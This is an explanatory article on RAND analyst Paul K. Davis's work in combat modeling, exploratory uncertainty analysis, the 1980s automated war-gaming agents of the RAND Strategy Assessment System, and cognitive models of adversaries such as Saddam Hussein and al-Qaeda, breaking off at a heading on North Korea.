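# Paul K. Davis on AI in modeling, wargaming and deterrence analysis at RAND

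## Who Paul K. Davis is and what he thinks models can do

Paul K. Davis is a defense analyst at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US Department of Defense. Since the early 1980s he has written about computer models of war and of the people who make decisions in it. He directed the RAND program that built the RAND Strategy Assessment System, in which artificial intelligence could replace the human players in a war game. The system was rule-based, meaning it made decisions by following if-then rules that people had written. Machine learning, which derives a model from data, came into his work much later. Much of his writing concerns deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to act by affecting what the opponent expects to gain or lose. To analyze deterrence, he builds cognitive models of adversaries, which are simple, explicit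 accounts of how an opponent sees a situation and weighs the options.

Davis studied chemistry at the University of Michigan and then earned a doctorate in chemical physics at MIT. He worked on the physics of rocket exhaust plumes at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves the Pentagon, before joining the government. In a set of tutorial slides, *Introduction to Multiresolution, Multiperspective Modeling (MRMPM) and Exploratory Analysis*, Davis (2005) dated his years in the Office of the Secretary of Defense to 1975–81. He listed his subjects there as nuclear programs and forces for distant wars, and entered "None" under "theory". He left the government for RAND, where he also became a professor in its graduate school. The biography in Davis and Bennett (2021), *Nuclear-Use Cases for Contemplating Crisis and Conflict on the Korean Peninsula*, describes him as a retired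 adjunct. RAND's list of his publications, as of December 2026, runs from 1982 to 2023.

### War games and combat simulations

A war game is an exercise in which players, human or automated, make decisions for the sides in a simulated conflict. Blue is one's own side and Red is the adversary. An agent is a computer model that makes a player's decisions. A combat simulation calculates the results of those decisions, such as how far a division gets in a day and how many tanks it loses. The two are often used together. Someone enters the players' orders into a computer, and the simulation runs until the next decision. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) used "war game" only for exercises with human players and called a run without human intervention a closed simulation.

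Neither a wargame nor a closed simulation can by itself test whether a plan for, say, defending a border will hold. In a wargame, good officers playing Red may find a line of attack that nobody on the staff had considered. But the game produces only one history, which depends on who played, and nobody can replay it a thousand times with slightly less warning or worse weather. Analysts can run a closed simulation a thousand times, but in every run Red does only what the programmers allowed for.

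In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) still rated people above machines alone at finding an intelligent adversary's plausible tactics, including "cheating." But he said this was no longer clear-cut, because a program that generated options "mindlessly" for a study of long-range strike had found important ones that his own team had missed. In *Analysis, Analysis Practices, and Implications for Modeling and Simulation*, Davis and Henninger (2007) recommended a family of tools in which people keep a prominent role. They thought computer models could not yet compete with human games and expert judgment in many cases.

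### The base of sand

*The Base of Sand Problem* grew out of a workshop of model builders at RAND in December 1989. The Pentagon was then linking simulations across networks and planning to replace many field exercises with them. Davis and his co-author Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, thought the Pentagon cared far too little whether the models were right. Little money went into collecting evidence about how combat works. Military organizations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one faster, or because it agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned.

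The results could mislead the people who trained on them. Some war games gave each patch of map a single average terrain, so officers wrongly learned that an army could not cross certain regions. Others underrated surprise and rapid maneuver, so officers learned that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers. But as Davis and Blumenthal noted, the raw ratio of forces has borne no relationship to who won battles. The historical data make sense only after an analyst adjusts for factors such as terrain, preparation and training. Those values may be unknown before a battle, so such models sometimes describe past battles better than they predict the next one.

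Their most telling example is from 1989, when NATO policymakers considering deep cuts asked for the "operational minimum", the smallest force that could still cover the front. Estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the analysts who presented them did not at first mention the disagreement. A year later, when the United States was considering an offensive against the Iraqi army in Kuwait, most analysts' models dealt almost exclusively with defense.

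Others had made similar criticisms before. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, had called the scientific understanding of conventional war "relatively primitive", and The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, traces the criticism to analysts of the early 1970s. Davis and Blumenthal were insiders who offered examples from their own experience and did not systematically count good and bad models. They also criticized RAND's work, conceding in a footnote that nobody had yet calibrated or tested the method RAND's own system used to adjust the strength of forces to the situation.

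They wanted a new Pentagon office to sponsor military science, including historical research, open comparison of models and published disagreements. They also wanted people to stop treating models as "answer machines" and instead use them to explore and to record what is known, including the uncertainties. Davis spent much of the next three decades working on the use of models for exploration.

### Exploration and the halt problem

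Davis starts from the problem of deep uncertainty. Jan Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* uses the term for decisions where the people involved don't know or don't agree on how the system behaves, how likely its possible futures are, and how much weight to give each outcome. War planning usually involves this kind of uncertainty, but for many years the Pentagon planned around single detailed scenarios. Davis wrote that a well-meaning committee had simply picked each scenario, which was neither a meaningful best estimate nor a prudent worst case. One consequence he recalled was that analysts of the Persian Gulf in the 1980s prepared so exclusively for a Soviet invasion that they were still shifting their focus when Iraq attacked Kuwait in 1990.

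Exploratory analysis means running a model across many combinations of assumptions to see which conclusions hold throughout. Davis often applied it to the halt problem, in which an army invades a weaker neighbor at short notice and the defenders must stop it early, mostly with aircraft and missiles. In *Exploratory Analysis of "The Halt Problem"*, Davis and Carrillo (1997) ran a simple spreadsheet model through many tens of thousands of cases.

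A much simpler version fits on one line. Say the attacker stops after losing N vehicles. The defender has A aircraft, each destroying k vehicles a day, and they start work d days late. The attacker moves v kilometers a day. Then

distance = v × (d + N / (A × k))

In an invented example, an attacker stops after losing 3,000 vehicles (N = 3,000). If 100 aircraft each destroy 5 vehicles a day, the attacker stops after 6 days. At 50 km a day, it has advanced 300 km by then. Halving the kill rate doubles the distance to 600 km.

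Suppose the defender's capital is 650 km from the border. A forecast that the invasion will stop at 300 km would reassure a planner. Ordinary sensitivity analysis, which changes one assumption at a time around a best estimate, would be little more alarming. If the kill rate is halved, or the aircraft arrive six days late, or the attacker moves twice as fast, the invasion still stops at 600 km, just short of the capital. The attacker reaches the capital only when some of these changes occur together.

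| What goes wrong | 100 aircraft | 200 aircraft | 100 already in the region | 200 already in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 km | 150 km | 300 km | 150 km |
| Half the kill rate | 600 km | 300 km | 600 km | 300 km |
| Aircraft six days late | 600 km | 450 km | 300 km | 150 km |
| Attacker twice as fast | 600 km | 300 km | 600 km | 300 km |
| Half the kill rate, late | 900 km, lost | 600 km | 600 km | 300 km |
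| Half the kill rate, fast attacker | 1,200 km, lost | 600 km | 1,200 km, lost | 600 km |
| Late, fast attacker | 1,200 km, lost | 900 km, lost | 600 km | 300 km |
| All three | 1,800 km, lost | 1,200 km, lost | 1,200 km, lost | 600 km |

With 100 aircraft, the capital falls if at least two of three things go wrong: the aircraft arrive late, the attacker moves fast, or kill rates are poor. Doubling the fleet saves the capital unless the aircraft are late and the attacker is fast. Keeping the original 100 in the region, where they cannot be late, saves it unless kill rates are poor and the attacker is fast. A planner using only the single forecast would see the larger fleet halve the advance but would see no benefit from regional basing, because the forecast assumes that no aircraft are late. Across the eight cases, the two measures save the capital equally often, and using both saves it every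 time.

Davis's own designs had the same form with more columns. His 2005 slides include a plan of about 2,500 cases for a short-warning invasion. It varies the size of the invading force (3, 6 or 12 divisions), the number of allied brigades, the terrain, the weapons on both sides and the day US deployment starts, from ten days before the attack to five days after. The slides also list clever enemy moves that could make a defense fail, such as chemical attacks on airbases or fast ground movement without massing. Davis still wanted human games to find moves like these, because an analyst can put them into a table only after somebody has thought of them.

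### Several models of one problem

The number of runs needed to explore a model grows quickly with the number of uncertain inputs. Running every combination of eight inputs with five values each takes about 390,000 runs, and a detailed combat model has far more than eight inputs. Davis therefore wants a small model for exploring, with about 3 to 12 inputs, though a small model can be plausible and still be wrong.

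Davis gets around this with multiresolution modeling, which means building related models of one problem at different levels of detail and checking them against each other. In the halt example, an analyst can enter the kill rate directly as 5 or calculate it from 2 flights a day, 5 weapons a flight and a 50 percent chance that each weapon destroys a vehicle. A detailed simulation of aircraft over woodland might put that chance at 25 percent, which would justify using a kill rate of 2.5 as the bad case in the simple model.

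Davis, a chemist by background, likes to point out that physics has long described the same gas at two levels, with thermodynamics for pressure and temperature and statistical mechanics for the molecules. The detailed theory explains the simple laws, but it also has to agree with them. He wants detailed and simple combat models to inform each other in the same way. The usual practice was to assume that the most detailed model was correct and adjust the others to fit it.

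Davis considers a simple model consistent with a detailed one if two procedures give answers that agree closely enough for the question at hand. The first is to run the detailed model and summarize its final state. The second is to summarize the detailed model's starting state and run the simple model from there.

Passing the test is harder, partly because averages mislead. Suppose the aircraft destroy 7.5 vehicles a day in open country and 2.5 in woodland, and the two settings are equally likely. The average is 5, so the simple model gives a 6-day war. But the war would last 4 days in open country and 12 in woodland, for an average of 8. The National Academies called relating levels conceptually very difficult and found that very few military researchers had attempted it rigorously. Davis agreed that it takes work. He estimated that a good simple model would cost perhaps $500,000, compared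 with $5 million for a detailed one, and denied that faster computers would remove the need for either kind.

In *Broad and Selectively Deep*, the latest item on RAND's list, Davis (2023) turned this into advice for a whole project. He advises analysts to plan from the outset to report their results with a relatively simple model and a story that cover the whole problem, supported by richer models, and to go into detail only where the argument needs it. The paper's cases include the halt problem and the rocket plumes from his first job. Davis also asks for software that warns users when they apply a rule of thumb outside the range where it works, which suggests that modeling still depends heavily on the modeler's judgment.

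### What analysts owe the people they advise

So far the uncertainty has been about inputs. Davis and Popper (2019), in *Confronting Model Uncertainty in Policy Analysis for Complex Systems*, want analysts to deal just as routinely with uncertainty about the model itself, and with the differences of perspective that shape it. For example, every cell of the table above assumes that the attacker stops after a fixed number of losses, but a real army might break much earlier, or keep going because its leaders are afraid to stop.

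Analysts can treat some of this uncertainty as additional inputs to vary. Frederick Lanchester's classic combat equations make each side's losses depend on the sizes of both forces. Red's losses, for example, follow dR/dt = −K × B^e × R^f, where R and B are the strengths of Red and Blue. The exponents e and f are uncertain, so Davis would vary them along with the other inputs. Varying them doesn't account for factors the equation leaves out. Davis is scathing about modelers who omit morale or leadership because they cannot measure it, since omitting a factor amounts to assuming that it has no effect.

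Davis and Popper say that the methods exist but the culture has to change, and they look to policymakers to demand that change. They suggest that people may in time regard analysis that ignores these uncertainties as "fatally flawed", the phrase Davis and Blumenthal used in 1991 for the Pentagon's whole approach to models. Demands from the top have had mixed results, though. Davis himself reports that Donald Rumsfeld, as secretary of defense, told the Pentagon in 2001 to plan for a wide range of circumstances, but that much of its analysis stayed with the familiar big-war scenarios.

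Perhaps for that reason, *A New Ethical Principle for Analysts Who Use Models* (Davis, 2021) puts the duty on analysts. Good analysts already feel bound to state their assumptions, but in practice this often means a slide of fine print that busy officials see as "tail-covering" and reviewers delete. Davis would require analysts to show how the results change when major assumptions vary together. They would then have to show the client how to hedge by choosing strategies that can take on new missions, adapt to new circumstances and survive shocks. Model builders would have a matching duty to make such analysis possible. Davis finds it odd that policy analysts have no code of ethics to which these duties could be added.

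Davis argues that newer methods of uncertainty analysis lead to a well-hedged action. He concedes that older methods did not help people converge on a choice, so officials facing a deadline could fairly complain that they asked for an answer and got a table. He thinks the first chart an official sees should show the circumstances in which each option works, and the next should show what more protection would cost. He compares this to home insurance, where most people buy fire cover, think about the deductible and may decline flood cover if it costs too much. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defends a related RAND method, Robust Decision Making, on similar grounds.

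The halt table supports Davis up to a point. An official who can afford both measures has a clear answer. One who can afford only the aircraft or only the basing has to judge whether late arrival is a bigger danger than a poor kill rate, which requires the probabilities that nobody could agree on. The answer also depends on the range of values the analyst tested. If the attacker covers 150 km a day instead of 100, even 200 aircraft already in the region, at half the kill rate, stop it only at 900 km. Davis lists ignorance of the right ranges among the barriers to the method. He is offering a decision aid, a tool that informs a person's decision without making it. His 2021 paper cites no trial in which officials who used one chose better than officials who got a single forecast.

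## The automated war games of the 1980s

Davis's first big project at RAND tried to make war games as repeatable as simulations. It grew out of a 1978 finding by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, that U.S. analysis of nuclear strategy had serious weaknesses. The simulations left out politics, allies and the fear of escalation. Human games included them but were hard to repeat. Shukiar (1985) explained in *Automated War Gaming* that even asking the same team to play again with one decision changed didn't help much, because the players already knew how the first game had gone.

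Davis and Winnefeld (1983) saw practical obstacles to holding more games. In *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, they wrote that players lose interest after a few repetitions and that a standing group of experts is expensive. They also thought the existing simulations modeled the wrong kind of war. American analysts mostly calculated the results of one massive exchange of missiles. Fritz Ermarth, whose 1978 article they quote at length, believed that Soviet planners paid far more attention to surprise, timing and keeping control of their forces. If he was right, the standard calculations left out much of what the Soviet Union would consider before starting a war, and therefore much of what might deter it.

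Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, led the search for something better, and the Pentagon asked for proposals in 1979. A RAND group under Carl Builder proposed to automate the players. Work on the RAND Strategy Assessment Center (RSAC) began in April 1980, and Davis took charge of it in 1981 after leaving the government. The software later became known as the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS).

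### Four agents, and several Ivans and Sams

A traditional political-military game has a Red team, a Blue team and a control team, which speaks for all other countries and rules on the results of battles. RAND replaced them with four computer models. The Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, and the Blue Agent made them for the United States. The Scenario Agent, later renamed the Green Agent, made them for all other countries. The Force Agent kept track of the world's military forces and calculated what happened when they fought. People could take over any of these roles, so a team of American officers could play against the Red Agent.

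The Scenario Agent dealt with questions such as whether Spain would let American aircraft use its bases or whether France would join the fighting. It used a type of behavior that the analyst chose for each country, rather than a model of, say, French cabinet politics. A "reluctant" ally, for example, was slow to act unless it saw its own interests at stake.

Nobody knew how Soviet or American leaders would behave in such a war, so RAND built alternative models of them, called Ivans and Sams. An analyst defined an Ivan by choosing values for nine traits, including his ambitions, his appetite for risk, his opinion of the enemy's will, and the losses he would accept. If the United States put its forces on worldwide alert, Ivan 1, who is adventurous and contemptuous of the Americans, might see this as timid and press on, while Ivan 2 might become afraid and change his plans. Ivan 1 would also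 worry if American troops started arriving in the region.

In 1982 the program tested an interim version on a Soviet invasion of Iran. Five runs varied the posture of American forces, the version of Sam or the behavior of other countries. In one run, Red called off the invasion because the American rapid deployment force was arriving too fast. Others ended with Iran partitioned. Pentagon studies normally started from a scenario, but here the scenario was a result, so anyone who wanted to study a particular war had to find the assumptions that produced it. The automation was still partial, and a run needed four or five operators and a supervising analyst. A cycle of moves could take 20 minutes.

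### The first Red Agent

William Jones and James Gillogly built the original Red Agent, which RAND demonstrated to officials in January 1981. *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (Davis, 1984) describes how the program chose its actions. It represented each situation as a point in a 15-dimensional space, using 15 numbers for such things as the location and level of the conflict. The builders had chosen actions in advance for a limited set of points. When a new situation came up, the program calculated its distance from every stored point and took the action stored with the nearest, which it treated as the most similar situation.

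In an invented example with two dimensions, the first number is the intensity of the fighting and the second is the enemy's degree of mobilization, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The builders have stored "hold" at (5, 6) and "escalate" at (8, 3), and the war has now reached (6, 3). The distance to each stored point is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so "hold" is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, away and "escalate" is √(2² + 0²), or 2, away. Red escalates because that point is closer.

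Suppose another programmer had scored mobilization from 0 to 5. The second number in each pair would be halved, and the three points would become (6, 1.5), (5, 3) and (8, 1.5).

| Stored action | Distance, original scale | Distance, second scale halved |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Escalate | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Red's choice | Escalate | Hold |

Red holds back only because someone picked a different scale. The war and everyone's opinion of the Soviet leadership are unchanged. The real program had 15 such scales for what Davis called "apples-and-oranges" dimensions, and the builders set them by judgment. An analyst who asked why Red had escalated could learn only that a certain stored case was the closest match. Soviet specialists who disagreed with the choice would have had no statement about Soviet behavior to debate.

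The first two generations of the Red Agent chose actions by matching the current situation against about 400 stored ones. Gillogly was soon among the critics of this method. In *Design for an Advanced Red Agent for the Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Steeb and Gillogly (1983) doubted that one set of weights could suit attack, retreat and resupply. Each stored action was also a single response, so the agent could not coordinate moves over several weeks. Adding more cases would not have fixed the method, because even if each of the 15 dimensions describing a situation had only two values, there would be 32,768 combinations.

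Still, the demonstration persuaded officials that a program could make plausible decisions quickly, and they paid for more work. Plausibility was a weak test, since an observer can find a decision plausible without knowing whether the reasons behind it make sense.

### Rules that people could read

The early Scenario Agent consisted of if-then rules written in ROSIE, a RAND programming language that resembled English. A user could call up the rule behind a decision and change it on the spot. But ROSIE was slow, so RAND developed a more specialized language called ABEL, which translated the rules into the C programming language and, by Davis's estimate, ran at 500 to 1,000 times the speed of the original ROSIE.

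Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) give a simple example of a rule in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*. If NATO is mobilizing, then a particular Ivan treats this as strategic warning of a general conventional war in Europe. A specialist who thinks Soviet leaders would read mobilization differently can see which line to dispute. But somebody has to write everything down, because without rules like this one the model cannot represent strategic warning.

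Davis complained that colleagues were emotionally attached to code that was "transparent line-by-line but opaque as a whole". He preferred decision tables, which ABEL could run directly as code. A table lists the combinations of conditions and the decision for each, so gaps in the rules are easier to spot.

### War plans with branches

The agents next needed sensible options to choose from. In *Improving the Military Content of Strategy Analysis Using Automated War Games*, Davis and Williams (1982) proposed "analytic war plans". Each is a strategy for a whole war, with branches for what the enemy might do and how battles might turn out. A more detailed version, the branched script, lays out the military moves over time. The Red and Blue agents would always be following some plan, and would skip their chances to reconsider it as long as events stayed within its limits.

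Davis thought this was realistic as well as convenient. He drew on Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who also studied how organizations make decisions. Simon held that people in large organizations mostly follow recipes, watch for a few signs that something has gone wrong, and seldom go back to first principles.

Steeb and Gillogly worked through a simplified invasion of Iran. Thirty days before the invasion, Red has four scripts: occupy northern Iran, occupy all of Iran, occupy the whole Persian Gulf, or give up the invasion and only support rebels. The program first removes the scripts whose essential conditions aren't met. It removes occupying the Gulf because Red has too few troops, and supporting rebels because that is a fallback for when Iran's government looks stable or the opposition looks too strong. It then scores the remaining two on less essential conditions, such as the number of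 American carriers nearby and the resistance expected from Iran's army, and occupying all of Iran scores higher.

Red simulates the plan before committing to it. In the simulation, the United States mobilizes 28 days before the invasion and asks its allies for bases, and their answers affect how quickly its troops can deploy. On the eve of the invasion, the program checks whether the plan is still on track. If too few Soviet divisions are in position, it goes back and tries mobilizing two days earlier or mobilizing a larger force. If none of the adjustments works, it turns to the plan for northern Iran. Anyone who disagrees with the result can find the condition that decided it, which was impossible with the first Red Agent.

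The design also divided decisions by rank. The national command level represented the president and the National Security Council, or their Soviet counterparts, and chose the plan. Commands for individual theaters, such as central Europe, filled in the details and sent orders to the Force Agent. When a theater's plan broke its limits, its command requested new guidance.

### How the modeled leaders chose

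By 1986 the model of national leaders made a decision in roughly these steps:

1. It condensed the details of the war into a few judgments, chiefly the current status, the prospects and the risks.
2. It revised its assumptions about the opponent, about other countries and about how combat works.
3. It projected the war forward.
4. It decided whether to escalate, then what to aim for, and then which strategy and war plan to use.
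5. It tested the chosen plan in a game within the game, and either adopted it or went back to try another.

To illustrate the intended style of reasoning, Davis and colleagues imagine a leader summing up after hours of briefings. He has achieved his main objectives. He could push on, but further progress looks marginal and the risks look big, so he decides to consolidate his gains and wind down.

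The test in the last step used Red's own picture of Blue, which could be wrong. Red might expect a timid Sam and launch an invasion that succeeded in the projection, then meet a firm Sam in the actual game. It could then switch to a different picture of Sam for later projections, though Shukiar noted that it might overreact and assume an opponent more extreme than the real one. RAND wanted the games to include such mistakes because it thought misjudgment was a likely cause of nuclear war. In the early design, however, Red's model of Blue contained no model of Red. Steeb and Gillogly recognized that representing deception would probably require one.

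The rules for escalation needed a separate study. Davis and Stan (1984) reviewed unclassified Soviet and Western writing on the subject in *Concepts and Models of Escalation*. They distinguished spreading a war to new places from using more destructive weapons, because a leader can do either or both. They warned against taking the rules straight from military doctrine and against assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Western ones.

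In their own view, the Soviet Union would go to great lengths to avoid nuclear war, even accepting limits on the fighting that its official writings deplored. If its leaders felt gravely threatened and saw no political way out, they would fight as they had trained, decisively and with the aim of destroying the opponent. NATO tended to take small steps meant to restore deterrence. The two sides also seemed to differ on what counted as escalation. Soviet writers appeared to treat the use of chemical weapons more as a matter of tactics.

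These were interpretations of texts, and Davis and Stan expected colleagues to disagree with some of them. They wanted the RSAC to hold rival sets of rules, and said no set would be an "answer machine".

### What Davis made of artificial intelligence

Davis came to the program with no background in AI or computer science, and by 1984 he was "very enthusiastic" about it. In his account of RAND's experience, he rejected the view that AI was just another set of programming techniques. Traditional modelers concentrated on quantities, but decisions about escalation depend heavily on judgments that are hard to express as numbers, such as whether an alliance will hold together. He thought his team would have struggled to represent such judgments, or the way commands are organized, without the influence of AI.

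He was less impressed by the people who built expert systems, the rule-based programs that then dominated applied AI. In his caricature, a "knowledge engineer" finds a tame expert, extracts all his rules and puts them in a program. Proponents seemed to him to have "a veritable antipathy for theory". They talked about "knowledge" and "rules" where he would have talked about models.

The method depends on having an expert. A physician has seen many patients and knows how they fared, but nobody had fought a nuclear war, or a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation* (Davis, 1988) still described a field without acknowledged experts or experimental data. Under those conditions, a set of plausible rules can have large gaps that nobody notices. Davis wanted an explicit theory of the decision so the builders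 could see which cases the rules covered. The RSAC's agents alerted the user when they had only very general guidance for a situation. Without such structure, he wrote, a system has little knowledge of its own shortcomings and the "potential for disaster".

Davis's argument for theory is convincing within limits. Laying out a decision process in steps exposes missing rules, but it can't show that the existing rules are right.

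The staff included computer scientists, historians, retired officers, economists and psychologists, who in some cases took months to recognize that they had misunderstood each other. Davis noticed that people tended to think a moderate number of rules could capture any expertise except their own. He also found that AI specialists were useful consultants, but that people who cared about the military problem learned enough AI to build the system themselves.

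### Use and evaluation

In 1981 the RSAC's staff interviewed about 50 potential users, from civilian analysts to generals. Most seemed comfortable with the idea of using war games for analysis, but many were unsure that automated ones would work. Three years later Davis reported that the automated game ran but did not have "anything like an adequate number" of war plans or top-level rules.

By 1985 RAND was preparing to transfer part of the system to the government, and a study of NATO's defenses was using the Force Agent, the system's combat model, which a person could operate without the automated leaders. The combat model therefore found an early use, while the AI players were still prototypes. Part of the combat model was also still untested, as Davis admitted in 1991.

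Davis and colleagues accepted that nobody could validate the models of national leaders in the usual sense. They proposed judging them instead by whether they usually did as well as the control teams in human games, whether they included the factors that experienced officials thought important, and whether they helped analysts think more sharply. After several small seminar games, some with former policymakers, they judged that the prototypes went a long way toward covering the issues the participants cared about, a conclusion they called "inherently and unabashedly subjective". A model could meet all three standards and still be wrong about Soviet leaders in the same way as the experts who approved of it.

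Outside the program, Ralph Channell of the Naval Postgraduate School wrote *Problems in Modeling Navies* (Channell, 1988), which lists the RSAS among its subjects. He presented a draft at a National Defense University workshop on "thinking Red" in war games. Davis spoke at the university's June 1988 workshop on the same theme, and RAND published his talk as *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989).

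One of his two examples was an assessment of flexible response, NATO's policy of keeping the option of answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. He said it illustrated how the rigor needed for modeling can change fundamental perceptions of escalation and de-escalation. The 1986 report suggests that this can happen because a rule has to specify the circumstances in which a leader would use nuclear weapons. Two analysts who seem to disagree about Soviet intentions may then discover that they agree about what Soviet leaders would do in a given situation and disagree only about how likely that situation is.

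His other example was a Soviet attack on NATO's Central Region, which ran through West Germany. The results depended critically on the strategy Red's commanders used. Most combat simulations had a single strategy written into their databases, where few users would think to question it. In the RSAS, an analyst could replace the strategy and run the war again, much as Davis later varied warning times and kill rates in exploratory analysis. Eight years into the program, he told the workshop that Red Agents had "enormous, even revolutionary, potential".

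## Models of how adversaries decide: Saddam Hussein, al-Qaeda and North Korea

The automated Red Agents did not outlast the Cold War. Kulick and Davis, in *Modeling Adversaries and Related Cognitive Biases* (2003), recall that the RSAS ran to about a million lines of code and that almost nobody outside RAND used all of it. Davis concluded that automated leaders cost far too much for the insight they gave, and that their complexity got in the way of clear thinking. He continued to model how adversaries reason but gave up the automation. His models of the 1990s were diagrams and small tables on briefing slides, which officials could argue about in a meeting.

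### Two models of Saddam Hussein

Davis built the first of these models with a RAND colleague, John Arquilla, around the time Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Davis and Arquilla (1991) set out the general method in *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict* and applied it to the Gulf crisis in a companion report, *Deterring or Coercing Opponents in Crisis*. They want analysts to build at least two models of an opponent and keep using them throughout. Governments tend to settle on one best estimate, and officials who push a contrary view face serious consequences. Appointing a devil's advocate often doesn't help. If the procedure requires a second model, nobody has to volunteer as the dissenter.

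In one of Davis and Arquilla's models, Saddam was an incrementalist. He was ruthless and ambitious, but an earlier setback had made him cautious, and he took easy gains as they came up. American intelligence agencies held roughly this view before August 1990. In the other model he was a conqueror, with grandiose ambitions, contempt for American staying power and paranoid tendencies that had some basis in fact. They developed this second model partly by taking Saddam's more bitter and bombastic speeches seriously.

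They drew a diagram for each model of Saddam, showing how he would see Iraq's money troubles. Both Saddams worried about low oil prices, American trade restrictions and debts to Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The incrementalist saw an economic problem, while the conqueror saw a plot by the United States and the Gulf states that stood between him and his place in history. In *Protecting Weak and Medium-Strength States*, Davis (1997) thought that nearly all experts would have accepted every factor in both diagrams as significant. But the prevailing view of Saddam gave some of them little emotional weight.

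Both models assume what Davis and Arquilla call limited rationality. The leader compares a reasonable set of options. He estimates the probable, best and worst outcomes of each and rates them from Very Bad to Very Good, though he may be badly wrong about all of them. For Saddam, Davis and Arquilla turned such ratings into numbers and added them up, using weights that depended on which version of Saddam they were modeling, with little weight on the worst case for a risk-taker.

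In an invented example, a leader wants his neighbor's port, and an outside power threatens to bomb his army if he takes it. Very Bad outcomes score 1, Bad 2, Marginal 3, Good 4 and Very Good 5. Cautious leaders and risk-takers both put 40 percent of the weight on the likely outcome. A cautious leader puts another 50 percent on the worst outcome and 10 percent on the best, while a risk-taker reverses those two weights.

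| Option | Likely | Best | Worst | Cautious leader's score | Risk-taker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | Marginal | Good | Bad | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Seize the port | Marginal | Very Good | Very Bad | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Seize the port after foreign troops arrive | Bad | Marginal | Very Bad | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Before any troops arrive, the cautious leader negotiates and the risk-taker seizes the port, although they agree about every outcome. Without the threat of bombing, the worst result of an attack would be only Bad, and even the cautious leader would narrowly prefer to attack, by 2.7 to 2.6. The threat therefore deters him, but it lowers the risk-taker's score for attacking only from 3.9 to 3.8. To stop the risk-taker, the outside power has to spoil his hopes of success, for example by putting troops in the port before he moves.

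A leader's weights can also change. Davis and Arquilla drew on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people accept more risk when they are unhappy with their situation. By this logic, economic pressure can make a leader harder to deter. Davis gives the example of Japan's leaders before Pearl Harbor, who apparently believed they had no choice.

For the invasion of Kuwait, Davis also broke the risks down into their causes. In his table, Saddam rates the risk of invading as Low if he thinks the United States won't defend Kuwait and probably won't send forces to Saudi Arabia, even if he expects very bad consequences should those forces come. If he rates the likelihood of their coming one step higher, as Marginal, the risk jumps to High. Washington's warnings that summer were diplomatic messages of varying firmness and a very small military exercise, and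 Davis thought it easy to understand why Saddam was unimpressed.

### What came before the invasion

Davis has given conflicting accounts of when this work began. In the 1997 paper, he wrote that he and Arquilla started after Iraq invaded Kuwait and "therefore had no trouble constructing a model to explain it". In 2002 he wrote that they had started before the invasion and had run a war game in July 1990 for officials from several agencies. The players spent two hours repeating that any threat to Kuwait would be bluster, then used an early version of the alternative Saddam to work through what they would do if it wasn't. One player, a senior intelligence officer, was perhaps the first person in the government to conclude that Iraq would invade. The invasion came a few weeks after the game, and Davis and a colleague sent senior officials a short paper on the options that same day.

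The two accounts are compatible if the game used only a rough sketch of the conqueror, which would fit Davis's statement that they began modeling "in earnest" after the invasion. In that case, the detailed explanation of why Saddam invaded is hindsight. The game was also an exercise in what to do if he threatened Kuwait, not a forecast that he would.

The team's models came closest to a forecast during the crisis, when American strategists feared that Saddam would split the coalition against him by offering a compromise withdrawal from Kuwait. Davis says that the models correctly predicted Saddam's behavior through February 1991, including his failure to make such an offer. He also says that his team wrote papers for officials during the war. If those papers contain the prediction, they would be better evidence than a later recollection.

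### Al-Qaeda as a system

Saddam made Iraq's big decisions himself, so Davis could reasonably model one man. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Davis had to consider al-Qaeda, an organization whose members wanted different things. He and Brian Jenkins, a RAND specialist on terrorism, worked on the problem together and published *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* in 2002.

Davis doubted that it was worth spending much time modeling how Osama bin Laden thought. The United States was unlikely to find a way to deter him, and Davis preferred that it kill or capture such leaders. But al-Qaeda also depended on lieutenants, foot soldiers, suppliers, wealthy financiers living in other countries, heads of friendly states, sympathetic populations and people who gave it moral support. A measure that fails with one of these groups may work on another. A financier with a business and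 a comfortable life, for example, has much more to lose than someone who has volunteered to die. Davis therefore wanted a separate model of each group, with at least two versions of each model.

In his papers on adversary modeling, Davis considered many ways to influence an adversary besides threatening punishment. They included diplomatic, psychological and economic measures as well as military ones, with aims such as demoralizing an army or undermining popular support for a government. His sketch of how a terrorist group chooses a target includes the group's logistics, skills and prospects of success. A government can therefore discourage an attack by making it look likely to fail, even if the attackers do not fear death.

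Davis took another example of an adversary with many decision-makers from the 2003 Iraq war. American forces used leaflets, e-mails, broadcasts and telephone calls to try to persuade Iraqi commanders to disobey orders or surrender. Davis pointed out that success depended on whether the messages got through and whether the commanders believed them. He listed different choices for Saddam, his generals, ordinary soldiers, city residents and zealots. For example, a soldier may desert because his unit has fallen apart, while a resident decides whether to hide fighters or report them.

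Morgan (2002), in *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East*, likewise suggested that some types of terrorists can be deterred. It is much harder to show that a particular measure deterred someone. If a financier stops paying, he may have feared arrest, changed his mind or run out of money, and a group that cancels an attack seldom explains why. Davis said plainly that his methods would work for terrorist groups, but his 2002 paper only outlines the parts that someone would have to model.

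### North Korea and the human game

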